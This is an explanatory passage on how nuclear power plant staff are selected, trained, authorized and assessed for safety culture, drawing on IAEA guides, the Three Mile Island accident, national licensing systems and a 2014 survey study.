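The company should define how medically fit staff must be for each post. A doctor should examine operating staff whose duties affect safety when they join and periodically after that. SSR-2/2 requires a health policy that covers alcohol and drugs, limits overtime and provides for rest breaks. SSG-75 adds that the company should strictly enforce the ban on alcohol and drug abuse and have a programme to detect such abuse.

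The company *may* give psychological tests to candidates for certain posts, and psychological criteria are among the factors for choosing managers and supervisors, but the guide doesn't specify any test or pass mark. The draft revision of SSR-2/2 is somewhat firmer, because it would require the health policy to ensure psychological as well as medical fitness for duty. The draft also refers to reducing "harmful stress" instead of just "stress", which is more realistic because nobody could run a control room without any stress.

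### Education by post

The plant manager, heads of department, shift supervisors and reactor operators should all have a background in engineering, reactor physics or nuclear technology. Managers should also have studied administration and personnel management. The guide describes what plants commonly do in more detail:

- Managers are usually university graduates in engineering or the physical sciences.
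- Safety engineers and shift technical advisers, who provide engineering advice to the crew, normally have a degree too.
- Supervisors often have a degree from a university or engineering college.
- Control room operators typically have a diploma from a technical school, and some have a degree.
- Field operators commonly have at least a secondary school diploma.

The IAEA cites its own 1999 world survey for these practices, so its 2022 guide describes what was normal more than 20 years earlier. The practices may well have changed little since then, but a regulator who wants to copy them should check.

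Under the guide, managers and technical specialists may reach the necessary competence through experience and training instead of a degree, where national regulations allow it. Before setting its criteria, the company should analyse what the country's schools and universities teach, because the same diploma can mean different things in different places. The company remains responsible for making sure that its own staff are properly qualified, even when they hold certificates from other bodies.

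### Three kinds of experience

SSG-75 distinguishes general plant experience, plant familiarity and breadth of experience. General plant experience is knowledge of how plants behave, which people can gain in various jobs at different sites. Plant familiarity is detailed knowledge of one plant, which people gain only by working there day to day in a particular post. Breadth of experience is knowledge beyond a person's own duties, such as what the maintenance department does with an operator's fault report. Many companies rotate staff between jobs to develop this breadth.

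According to the IAEA, general plant experience seems to last long after someone leaves the plant, but people lose plant familiarity rapidly once they stop doing the job regularly. The guide cites no studies for this, though it is plausible. An operator who hears an alarm may have very little time to remember which of several similar valves feeds which tank, and that recall depends on constant use. Engineers also replace equipment and rewrite procedures while the operator is away, so knowledge of the plant goes out of date in a way that knowledge of how water boils does not. SSR-2/2 therefore requires retraining for people who return to authorized duties after a long absence.

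The guide gives examples of how much experience each post needs:

| Post | Usual total | Minimum at nuclear plants | Minimum at the site or a similar one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | At least 10–15 years, and not less than 5 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Heads of operations, maintenance, quality assurance, training and technical support | At least 5–8 years | 2–3 years | 6 months |
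| Heads of nuclear safety and radiation protection, and those responsible for reactor physics | At least 4–6 years at nuclear facilities | 2–3 years | 6 months |
| Shift supervisor | At least 4–6 years | 2–3 years at an operating plant | 1 year |
| Control room operator | At least 3–4 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Field operator | 1 year | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Senior technician or skilled manual worker | At least 2–3 years | No separate figure | No separate figure |

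Shift supervisors need the most time at the site, which fits the guide's point about familiarity, since they are often in charge at night. Plant managers have no separate minimum for time at the site. They should have experience in several key areas of running a plant, such as operations and maintenance, so a complete outsider wouldn't qualify, but a manager from another nuclear plant could take over without having worked at the new one.

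Some of the figures would be hard to enforce. A minimum of "two to three years" leaves unclear whether two and a half years is enough. A plant manager usually needs at least ten to fifteen years to gain the expected experience, but it can take as little as five. The IAEA doesn't explain how it arrived at most of the figures, and it notes that countries may need different ones. A national regulator would have to choose a single number before it could reject anyone for having too little experience.

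The guide also warns that the number of years of experience matters less than the quality of that experience, the competence of the organization where the person gained it, and how much responsibility the person had. This is sensible, because a supervisor who spent the 1990s at Davis-Besse would have had many years of experience at a plant that set a poor example. The guide says companies should give considerable weight to written recommendations from instructors and former employers.

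### An invented example: two candidates for shift supervisor

Suppose a nuclear plant needs a shift supervisor and has two applicants, Novak and Lind. Novak spent 15 years at coal-fired plants and has worked at this plant for 18 months. Lind spent one year at a coal-fired plant and nine at nuclear plants, the last four in this plant's control room. The table compares them on the eight factors SSG-75 lists for managers and supervisors.

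| Factor | Novak | Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Management skills | Led a crew of 12 for six years | Has never led a shift |
| Experience | 16.5 years in total, 1.5 of them nuclear | 10 years in total, 9 of them nuclear |
| Education and training | Degree in mechanical engineering, introductory nuclear course | Technical diploma in nuclear technology, full operator training |
| Knowledge of plant operations | Strong on turbines and pumps, weak on the reactor | Strong throughout |
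| Psychological and medical criteria | Meets them | Meets them |
| Attitude to nuclear safety | Once stopped a turbine start over a vibration that nobody else minded | Follows procedures carefully but rarely questions senior colleagues |
| Attitude to learning | Studies reactor physics in the evenings | Reads reports of events at other plants |
| Attitude to developing staff | Two of his crew became shift leaders | Has coached four trainees |

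Novak has the year at the site that a shift supervisor needs, but not the two to three years at an operating nuclear plant. His record in leading people and running turbines is very good, but the panel can't tell from it whether he would recognise an unusual reactor fault, which a supervisor can't look up in the middle of an emergency. That gap remains even if, as his supporters could argue, the quality of experience counts for more than years.

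Lind exceeds every figure in the table of experience but doesn't fully qualify, because SSG-75 also expects a shift supervisor to have led a shift team as well as worked in one, and to have demonstrated leadership ability. Her reluctance to question senior colleagues is the more serious problem, because a shift supervisor may have to tell the operations manager that the reactor will stay shut down.

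The panel should probably appoint neither of them yet. Lind could work as a deputy under an experienced supervisor so that the plant can see whether she challenges people when it is her job. If she does, she is the better choice. Novak could become a control room operator much sooner, because the guide counts shift work at conventional plants towards that post. He would need only six more months to reach the two-year minimum of nuclear experience, plus the operator training and authorization.

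### How selection goes wrong

A plant can choose the wrong person by treating years of experience as proof of competence. Years are easy to count and to defend afterwards, so a personnel department may turn the guide's examples into a filter. The department would then reject Novak without reading about the turbine and accept Lind without asking whether she had ever led anyone. A regulator can make this worse if its inspectors check only the number of years in the file. SSG-75 recommends instead that plants assess each person's competence against set criteria before the person takes up the post, keep records of the assessment, and reassess people periodically.

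References can mislead too. The guide relies on them heavily, but a plant that wants to get rid of a poor supervisor has an incentive to write a favorable reference. A panel would do better to ask the former employer about particular decisions the candidate made than about the candidate's general character.

Haste is probably the bigger danger. If the current supervisor resigns with a month's notice, the other supervisors can cover the extra shifts for a time, but overtime limits and the need for rest soon restrict how much they can work. Managers then have a strong incentive to promote Lind right away and hope that she learns to lead.

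When no candidate meets the criteria, the IAEA recommends "a structured process" for deciding how to cover the vacancy temporarily, but the guide doesn't describe that process further. A sensible company would write it in advance, specifying who may stand in for whom and for how long, which decisions an acting manager may not make alone, and who must approve an extension. Otherwise a temporary arrangement can easily last for years. SSG-75 also lets plants bring in consultants or contractors so that staff can do safety work "without undue haste or pressure", but a contractor who has never worked at the site lacks the familiarity with it that a shift supervisor needs most.

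The draft revision of SSR-2/2 would add a rule for people who do a job while still training for it. Someone competent would have to supervise them, and review and verify everything they produce before it leads to any safety action or decision. This works well for an engineer's calculation, which can wait a day for review. It wouldn't work for an acting shift supervisor in an emergency unless a qualified supervisor was in the same room, and the plant could then put the qualified supervisor in charge instead.

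The draft also lists minimum crew sizes among the operational limits a plant has to stay within. A plant with too few people on shift would therefore be outside its limits, much as it would be if the reactor pressure were too high.

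## Training people and authorizing them to work

A crew of the right size can still fail if nobody in it has practised for the accident it faces. This happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room crew of the plant's second reactor all held personal licences from the NRC, the US regulator, but their decisions turned a stuck valve into the worst accident in American nuclear power.

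### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

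The operators judged how much water was in the system by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. The level was rising even though the pressure was falling, because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half the core melted, though little radioactive material escaped.

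President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate Three Mile Island. It found that the training of operators, engineers and supervisors was deficient and had "left them unprepared" for the accident. The training had put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had hired the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, to do part of the training, but the manufacturer's instructors didn't know exactly which procedures the plant used. At both companies, the people who understood the plant best had little contact with those who taught the operators.

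The manufacturer's simulator differed from the plant's control console in important ways. Before the accident, it couldn't show the pressurizer level rising while pressure fell, so the crew had never practised with the combination they faced in the accident.

They could at least have heard about it. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a corroded reactor head was found in 2002, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and they found the fault after about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed instructions to the other plants.

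The commission found that the training at Three Mile Island had met the NRC's standards and that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing exams, so the exams had evidently tested the wrong things.

GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which the audit office of the US Congress reviewed eight investigations of the accident, found that most investigators blamed equipment malfunctions, poor designs and inadequate procedures as well as training. Still, a crew that recognized the pattern could have closed a second valve behind the stuck one and kept the pumps running.

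### Starting from the job

Under the systematic approach to training, a plant works out what the person in each post has to do, then teaches and tests that. In a conventional course, instructors decide which subjects an operator ought to know. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Personnel Training and its Evaluation* recommended the systematic approach in 1996, and SSR-2/2, the requirements for operating power plants, now makes it compulsory for all major groups of plant staff.

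SSG-75, the guide on plant staff, covers the five phases (analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation) in half a page. A 2021 IAEA report, *Systematic Approach to Training for Nuclear Facility Personnel*, explains the technique. The report has a lower status than a safety guide because it gives expert opinion without the consensus of member states. A plant may use another technique as long as its training is systematic.

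Following one task through all the phases shows how they work. SSG-75 recommends training operating staff to recognize when their emergency procedures are no longer adequate and they should switch to the severe accident guidelines. The emergency procedures are detailed instructions for preventing damage to the core, while the severe accident guidelines apply once damage has begun or is imminent. By then the priority is to keep radioactive material inside the containment building, and the guidelines mostly offer options to weigh rather than steps to carry out.

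At many pressurized water reactors, the trigger is a temperature of about 650°C at the top of the core that the crew can't bring down. A shift supervisor who makes the move too late loses time on a core that can't be saved, but making it too early may mean giving up on a core that the crew could still have cooled.

### One task through five phases

The steps below are the IAEA's, but the plant and its figures are invented.

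**Analysis.** If supervisors in a drill moved to the guidelines 20 minutes late, the plant should first ask whether training is the right remedy. The procedure's trigger may be badly worded, or managers may have criticized people in earlier drills for acting too soon. The IAEA suggests checking whether the organization rewards incorrect behaviour or punishes correct behaviour, since training won't fix that.

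If training is part of the answer, a panel of experienced supervisors and an instructor analyses the task, coached by a specialist in the method. The panel rates the task's difficulty, importance and frequency. This task is hard, vital and almost never needed, so supervisors have to learn it at the start and practise it regularly afterwards. The panel then lists the knowledge, skills and attitudes the task requires. A supervisor has to know which instruments become unreliable in extreme heat, be able to judge a trend from the ones still working, and be willing to abandon a procedure the crew has been following for hours.

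The IAEA acknowledges that it is hard to set a standard for this kind of judgement. It is easy to check whether a technician has reassembled a pump, but much less obvious how quickly a good supervisor would decide that a reactor core cannot be saved.

**Design.** The designers turn the panel's list into training objectives, each with conditions, an action and a standard. The main objective might read: "Given a loss of all power and a core temperature above 650°C that is still rising after every cooling step in the procedures, declare the move to the severe accident guidelines within five minutes, without prompting." Smaller objectives support it, such as stating the trigger from memory or explaining why a particular gauge may mislead. The designers write the test questions before anyone writes the lessons, so that the test covers what the job requires rather than what the instructor taught.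 The IAEA advises at least two questions for each objective, partly so that someone who fails can take a different test.

**Development.** Instructors write the lessons and a guide for each simulator exercise. The guide sets out the starting conditions, the faults to introduce, the response expected from each crew member, common errors and the assessment criteria. The instructors run each exercise in real time to check that the simulator behaves as planned. They then test the material on a small group, ideally including a subject expert, a line manager and a few trainees.

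**Implementation.** The IAEA suggests that trainees spend about 70 percent of their time on activities and 30 percent listening. The supervisors might start in a classroom, then watch a demonstration, practise with an instructor's help, and finally take an assessed exercise in which the instructor doesn't intervene. In the discussion afterwards, they review their own decisions first. Anyone who doesn't meet the standard gets more training and a new test. If that person already works as a supervisor, good practice is to take them off the duties concerned until they pass.

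**Evaluation.** The plant then has to find out whether the training worked. The IAEA uses a model with four levels, named after the American training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick:

| Level | What it measures | What the plant can learn about this task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trainees' reactions | Whether supervisors found the exercises useful |
| 2 | Learning | Whether they make the move in time in an assessed exercise |
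| 3 | Behaviour on the job | Very little, because the task almost never comes up |
| 4 | Results for the plant | Nothing, unless a severe accident happens |

According to the IAEA, the first two levels aren't enough to show that a course worked. For this task, they provide nearly all the evidence a plant will ever have, and the same is true of most tasks that matter only in a disaster. Surprise drills help a little, because supervisors can't prepare for them. The results can also point to faults outside the training. If most crews are late by the same amount, the plant should probably review the procedure.

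Applying the full method to every job would be very expensive, so the IAEA recommends it for control room staff and others who can directly affect the reactor, a reduced version for most engineers, and very little of it for finance or restaurant staff. It concedes that the method may not be best for every job.

### Simulators and their limits

SSR-2/2 requires plants to provide a representative simulator. Under SSG-75, it should be a replica of the main control room, including the logbooks and communication systems. It should be able to produce random combinations of faults, and instructors should be able to freeze an exercise and run it backwards. When engineers change the plant, they should warn the training department early, because changing the simulator to match can take a long time.

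Control room operators, shift supervisors, their managers and technical support staff should do simulator exercises every year, with emphasis on rare situations such as accidents during a shutdown. Crews should train together. Instructors should assess individuals and teams against criteria set in advance, using validated checklists. Without these, an instructor may be tempted to pass a popular supervisor who eventually completed the exercise. According to the IAEA's 2021 report, shift crews usually receive 80 hours of continuing training a year, including simulator time and emergency exercises. Maintenance technicians typically need about 40.

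Simulators are least reliable for the task in the example. Engineers have usually not validated control room simulators for severe accidents, so SSG-75 recommends "a high degree of caution" in using them for that purpose. They model an intact core well but a melting one less reliably. An operator who practises on false readings may learn the wrong lesson, as the crew at Three Mile Island did from a simulator that left out the crucial pattern.

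A plant can still use its simulator for the first part of the accident, up to and including the decision to change over. For what happens after the core is damaged, the IAEA recommends separate computer models, classroom work and walks through the plant. It also recommends teaching staff how stress affects them in noisy, dark or smoke-filled places. No simulator can make people believe they are in danger, so even a crew that does extremely well in one may perform worse in a real accident.

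### Training managers

In a severe accident, the shift supervisor usually hands the main decisions to an emergency team that includes managers. SSG-75 therefore recommends training managers to estimate the state of the core, predict when the next important events will happen, choose a strategy and check whether it is working.

For routine work, managers should learn the relevant rules, the plant's systems, coaching, and how to find the root causes of events. They should also learn to present safety messages well and put safety before production. The IAEA's 2021 report adds decision making, managing change and the principles of finance. At some plants, people must work in the training department for a while before they can become senior managers. This rule is clever because it gives future managers a reason to care about the quality of the department.

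The IAEA's advice is less detailed for more senior posts. Most executives in the industry have already held senior posts at nuclear plants. For those who haven't, the IAEA calls it good practice to make sure they understand the standards and obligations involved, but it doesn't suggest a course, a number of hours or a test. In many countries, managers, including executives, are tested when they start and periodically afterwards, usually by the company or the plant.

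### When production gets in the way

Training takes people away from work that earns money. SSR-2/2 requires managers and supervisors to ensure that production needs do not "unduly interfere" with training. The word "unduly" leaves room for judgement. The rule probably allows a manager to cancel one session because a safety pump has failed, but probably not to cancel sessions every autumn because maintenance is behind schedule.

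A plant's ability to meet training requirements often depends on how many crews it employs. A control room needs staff for 8,760 hours a year, so with five crews, each covers about 1,750 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks works 1,840 hours, which leaves about 90 for training, illness and everything else. The usual 80 hours of training would leave only about 10. With a sixth crew, the margin before training rises to about 380 hours. A company that employs five crews to save money therefore limits the time available for training, even if no manager ever cancels a session.

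The IAEA's 2021 report lists too few shifts, managers' attitudes and clashes with maintenance shutdowns among the causes of poor training attendance. It also advises against training people in the evening or at weekends, because they learn less then. This is one of the easier rules for a regulator to check, because an inspector can compare the training schedule with the attendance records and ask about any gaps.

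SSG-75 also recommends that people who aren't directly responsible for the training review the programmes periodically, and that an outside organization review the plant's training plan. Without these reviews, the training department would be the only one evaluating its work.

### How good is the evidence?

The IAEA's 2021 report states that the systematic approach has proved its effectiveness over decades, but gives no figures to support this. In its description of a set of training standards, the IAEA credits the method with significant advantages over training that follows a curriculum, including consistency and management control. A later report, IAEA (2025), adds that many countries have accepted the method. That popularity makes the method harder to test, because if nearly every plant uses it, often at the regulator's insistence, there are hardly any other plants to compare them with.

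Unplanned shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer in the two decades after 1979, while plants were adopting systematic training and buying simulators that copied their own control rooms. But nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement came from training, because in the same years plants also rewrote their emergency procedures, improved their control panels and began sharing fault reports through a new industry body.

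Research on workplace training in general gives better evidence. A 2003 meta-analysis by the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that training improved learning, behaviour at work and organizational results by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect. But only about 6 percent of the studies reported any analysis of training needs beforehand. That analysis is the main difference between the systematic approach and an ordinary course, so the research supports training much more than it supports this method.

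Practising the actual task, with feedback, very likely helps a control room crew. The evidence that plants also need the committees, templates and matrices is weak, but they are probably worth the extra cost for the few jobs in which a mistake could damage the core.

### Which posts need authorization

Under section 7 of SSG-75, at least two groups of staff should hold an authorization as well as being qualified. The first is the people who directly supervise the operation of the plant and decide on safety measures, normally the shift supervisor and deputy. The second is the operators who handle instruments and controls important to safety.

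The guide also recommends formal authorization, granted by the operating organization itself, for the plant manager, the heads of operations and maintenance, directors in technical support and engineering, and some other operators, such as those who handle fuel. Contractors who work on equipment important to safety need authorization too. Someone from the operating organization who meets the same standard of competence should supervise these contractors.

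The company should assess each person against documented and approved criteria, which should include four things:

- knowledge of safe working practices and the regulations that apply to the job
- knowledge of the plant and its safety systems
- technical, interpersonal, administrative and management knowledge and skills
- minimum levels of education, training and experience

Attitude to safety is missing from this list, though the same guide makes it a criterion for hiring. A supervisor who has grown careless since joining could still meet all four criteria. Attitude may have seemed too subjective a reason for taking away someone's job. A company can add it, since the guide says the criteria should include these four and doesn't rule out others.

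Companies typically review authorizations every two to three years. They can withdraw or refuse to extend one if the person no longer meets the criteria, and any renewal should depend on a recent medical examination. Anyone who moves to another plant, or to another post that needs authorization, should go through a new assessment before starting.

When someone returns from a long absence, the company should consider what has changed in the plant and its procedures, and whether the person needs a new authorization. It can adjust the amount of retraining to the case. An operator back from four months of parental leave may need a few days of targeted training and a test, while one who missed the installation of a new control system may need to relearn much of the job.

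Self-authorization works least well for the plant manager. The head of operations reports to the plant manager, who can assess that person with some distance. But the company's executives, who are not on the list themselves, have to assess the plant manager. They probably chose the manager, and would have to admit a mistake to withdraw the authorization.

### Who should decide?

Countries differ on whether the company or the regulator should give permission. The United States, Britain and Finland show three ways of dividing the work:

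| | United States | Britain | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The regulator | The company | The regulator |
| Which people | Reactor operators and senior operators | People who control and supervise operations that affect safety | The responsible manager and a deputy, and control room operators |
| What the company does | Trains candidates and often writes the exam | Sets the criteria, assesses people and appoints them | Trains and proposes candidates |
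| What the regulator does | Approves the exam, runs the operating test and issues the licence | Inspects the company's arrangements and can declare a person unfit | Approves each person |

In the United States, Part 55 of the NRC's regulations requires a personal licence for anyone who operates a reactor's controls or directs those who do. Candidates take a written exam, with a pass mark of 80 percent, and an operating test. Senior operators, such as shift supervisors, answer 25 more questions and take a harder operating test, according to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*. The licence is valid for one facility only and lapses when the holder leaves the company. Otherwise it lasts six years, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Licensed operators also take an operating test every year.

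The American rules on absence are stricter than the IAEA's. To stay active, an operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the post each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duties.

Under eCFR section 55.40, plant companies may prepare, supervise and grade the written exams themselves, which makes the NRC less of an outside examiner. The exams now follow the job more closely, because the regulation, as published on FindLaw, requires the questions to draw partly on a systematic analysis of what licensed operators do.

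Licensing by the regulator has the advantage that the examiner doesn't lose money when a candidate fails. Every company also has to meet the same standard, and a licence gives operators some standing of their own when a manager presses them to keep a reactor running. But the crew at Three Mile Island had all passed the regulator's exams. Independence doesn't help much if the questions are poor, and a company may start to train people for the exam instead of the job. The American system also covers only control room staff, so a plant manager doesn't need an NRC licence.

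In Britain, condition 12 of the standard nuclear site licence requires the company to ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced people do work that may affect safety. The company also appoints "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation inspects how the company makes these appointments but doesn't examine the people appointed. If it notifies the company that it considers someone unfit, that person must stop acting in the role. French operators also authorize their own staff, whereas in Canada the regulator certifies people in key posts.

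The British system leaves responsibility with the licence holder, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety does. A company can't defend itself after an accident by saying that the regulator had passed the operator. Its managers also see people at work all year, while an examiner sees them for a few days, and the company can cover many more posts than a regulator could examine. But a company short of supervisors has an incentive to authorize someone who is not quite ready, and the regulator may not notice until an inspector looks at the file.

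Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 also covers management. Each licensee must appoint a responsible manager to see that the company follows the rules on nuclear safety, and the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) must approve that person before the appointment. STUK also approves control room operators. Having a responsible manager makes it clear whom to ask if something goes wrong.

Outside approval of managers also has risks. A company could propose a respected engineer with little real power and let others make the important decisions. A regulator that has approved a manager may also be slow to admit its mistake if the manager proves unsuitable. Outside approval still seems easier to justify for managers than for operators, because there are few enough managers to assess and they are the people a company is least able to judge impartially. For operators, the choice between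 the American and British systems probably matters less than whether the test includes the kind of accident they might face.

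## Assessing leadership and safety culture

A simulator test can show that a shift supervisor recognizes an accident in time, but not whether the same supervisor would delay a restart on an ordinary day while the plant manager waits for an answer. That decision depends partly on what happened to the last person who caused a delay. Requirements 12 to 14 of GSR Part 2 therefore deal with the organization as a whole.

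### What managers have to foster and assess

Under Requirement 12, everyone in the organization, from senior managers downwards, must foster a strong safety culture. Paragraph 5.2 lists what managers must advocate and support, including a common understanding of radiation risks, trust and consultation, a questioning attitude, and the reporting of problems, which includes telling people what the organization did in response. A technician who reports a leaking valve and hears nothing back may not report the next problem.

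In the August 2025 draft of its leadership guide, the IAEA also recommends that senior management make sure performance indicators don't discourage safe behaviour. If a plant pays a bonus for every month without a reported fault, staff will probably report fewer faults, even though just as many occur.

Under Requirement 13, the company must measure, assess and improve its management system. The people who run a process assess it, independent assessors check it, and senior management reviews the whole system at planned intervals. Independent assessors must have direct access to senior management and may not assess areas under their own line management, so a maintenance engineer could assess the training department but not the maintenance department. The assessors can still be employees, because the IAEA's definition of independence only rules out people who take a direct part in the work they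 assess.

Under Requirement 14, senior management must regularly commission assessments of leadership for safety and of safety culture in its own organization. These must include an independent assessment and a self-assessment that covers all levels and functions and uses recognized experts. Senior management must then communicate the results at all levels.

The executives who commission these assessments also choose the experts and are among the people being assessed. Sharing the results with staff helps a little, because those who complained about an executive in an interview can notice if the findings leave the complaint out. But the requirement doesn't specify how much of the report staff get to see, or how often "regularly" means.

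### Ten traits of a strong safety culture

Assessors compare a plant's safety culture with a description of a strong one, and for years they had several such descriptions. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, nuclear organizations struggled with guidelines that were similar in intent but different in structure. In 2016 the IAEA began merging them into what became the Harmonized Safety Culture Model of 2020. It drew on its own framework, those of two industry bodies, the World Association of Nuclear Operators and America's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and work by government institutions in Finland, Japan and the United States.

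The appendix to the draft leadership guide builds on this model. It has ten traits, divided into 43 attributes:

| Trait | Attributes | One thing it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Individual responsibility | 3 | People follow the standards and coach others when necessary |
| Questioning attitude | 4 | People stop when they are uncertain and seek advice |
| Communication | 5 | Leaders explain the reasons for their decisions |
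| Leader responsibility | 8 | Leaders provide enough staff and equipment for safety |
| Decision making | 4 | People prefer the prudent choice to one that is merely allowed |
| Respectful work environment | 5 | People ask for differing opinions and respect them |
| Continuous learning | 5 | The organization learns from others, including other industries |
| Problem identification and resolution | 4 | Staff report minor issues as well as major ones |
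| Raising concerns | 2 | Staff can report a concern confidentially |
| Work planning | 3 | Plans preserve safety margins |

The IAEA does not intend the model as a checklist, and it would work poorly as one because qualities such as trust are hard to verify by ticking a box. But the agency planned to use the model for additional criteria in its Independent Safety Culture Assessment, in which outside experts examine an organization, so a plant expecting an assessment will probably go through the traits one by one.

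### How an assessment works

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) presents an assessment as an opportunity to learn instead of a search for faults. Its five methods are document reviews, questionnaires, interviews, observations and focus groups. The draft leadership guide recommends choosing methods that complement each other and collecting data that represent every function and level. A team that visits only during office hours would miss most of the shift crews.

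Before collecting data, the team has to decide which parts of the organization to cover and how to protect people's anonymity. It also has to explain the purpose to staff, who will otherwise assume that the team is looking for someone to blame.

The team can start with documents such as minutes of safety meetings, lists of overdue repairs, reports of past events and the rules for managers' bonuses. These show what the company decided and what it paid managers for, which may differ from its safety policy.

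In a questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements about the plant, such as "safety takes priority over production". It is cheap and reaches hundreds of people, so the team can compare departments. But if the maintenance department scores badly on trust, the team can't tell why from the questionnaire.

Interviews are more informative when the assessors ask about particular events. "When did someone last stop a job here, and what happened next?" is a better question than "Is safety important here?", because everyone knows the expected answer to the second. In a focus group, a few colleagues of similar rank discuss such events, and the assessors listen for what the group treats as normal. Assessors also observe shift handovers and planning meetings, noting who speaks, who interrupts and which questions get an answer. People behave better when someone is watching, so one visit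 isn't enough.

Interpreting the data is harder than collecting it. In the IAEA's approach, assessors first describe the culture by looking for themes that recur across the methods, and only then judge it against a framework such as the ten traits. If they started with the framework, they might find only what it lists.

Assessors also have to uncover beliefs that people don't state. Edgar Schein, the American psychologist whose model of organizational culture is the most widely used in this field, distinguished three levels. The first is what a visitor can see, such as posters, and the second is what people say they value, such as the safety policy. The third is the assumptions people no longer notice, such as a shared belief that the engineers always exaggerate. Nobody would write that in a questionnaire, so assessors have to infer it from what people do. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear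 Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, a related manual about protecting plants from theft and sabotage, also calls for detailed interpretation to understand what drives staff behaviour.

Finally, the team reports to senior management, which should discuss the findings, tell staff what it will do and track each action until it has had the expected effect. The draft guide recommends that managers provide enough resources both to carry out the assessment and to deal with the problems it finds. If managers lack the resources to deal with those problems, staff learn that their honest answers don't lead to changes.

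### What counts as evidence: raising concerns

The trait "raising concerns" has only two attributes. The company must have an effective policy that supports people who raise concerns and doesn't tolerate retaliation against them. It must also offer at least one confidential way to raise a concern, independent of line management, and give the person timely feedback.

A company could write the policy and open a telephone line within a week, so their existence proves little. Assessors would learn more from evidence like this:

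| Method | Evidence for the trait | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Records of confidential reports, with replies and completed repairs | A poor appraisal for a technician soon after she reported a fault |
| Questionnaire | Contractors answer as favourably as managers | Managers' scores are far higher than everyone else's |
| Interviews | People describe a concern they raised and what came of it | People can recite the policy but know nobody who has used it |
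| Focus groups | Members openly disagree about a past decision | The group goes quiet when someone mentions a particular manager |
| Observation | A supervisor stops a job because of a trainee's question | The chair asks for concerns when people are already leaving |

The number of problems that staff report is hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the plant has few problems or that people are afraid to mention them. It helps to compare internal reports with those that staff take to the regulator. If internal reports fall while reports to the regulator rise, staff have probably lost confidence in their managers.

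The NRC takes a similar approach to safety culture in general in its inspection manual. Its inspectors can look at how well a company's corrective action programme identifies, ranks and resolves safety problems, and then study attitudes through observation, interviews and focus groups. The programme is a good place to start because it leaves years of dated records, which managers can't improve shortly before an inspection.

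### Do survey scores track safety performance?

An earlier NRC review reported that evidence linking safety culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, then studied almost the entire American nuclear industry. Two of them worked for the NRC and the third, Kenneth Koves, worked for INPO and later contributed to the IAEA's leadership guide, so they were unlikely to be sceptical of safety culture as a concept.

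In the summer of 2010, researchers surveyed staff at 63 sites, or 97 percent of the operating plants. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site. Of those invited, 48 percent responded, which gave 2,876 usable sets of answers. Respondents rated 110 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers dropped unclear and repetitive statements and grouped the remaining 60 into nine factors, such as management commitment, questioning attitude and training quality. They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

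The table shows how the overall score correlates with eight of these measures. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that plants with better scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
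| Inspection findings with wider causes, such as human performance | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across the 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The relationship is therefore very likely real, but it is modest. A plant's score and its shutdowns in 2010 shared about 14 percent of their variation, which is the square of their correlation. With only 63 sites, the true correlation between them could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to −0.57.

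The separate factors are less informative than they look. Management commitment had a correlation of 0.98 with the overall score, so it added almost no separate information. Together, the nine factors accounted for 24 percent of the variation in shutdowns in 2010, but with nine factors and only 63 sites, some of that would be expected by chance. The usual adjustment for this lowers the figure to 12 percent. The most consistent result was that plants where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more allegations in the same year (a correlation of −0.41) and the next (−0.48).

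Workers' ratings of their personal responsibility for safety had little relation to most of the measures. These ratings averaged 6.54 out of 7, probably because people rate their own attitudes more generously than their company's. Asking workers whether they take safety seriously is therefore a poor way to find out whether a plant is safe.

None of this shows that a better culture causes fewer problems. Staff answered between June and August, after some of the year's shutdowns, which may have lowered their opinion of the plant. Or a third factor, such as an owner short of money, may have caused both the low scores and the shutdowns. The figures for 2011 are weaker evidence than they may seem, because plants that do badly one year often do badly the next, and the analysis didn't adjust for that. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can't establish causes, and call for repeated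 surveys over several years.

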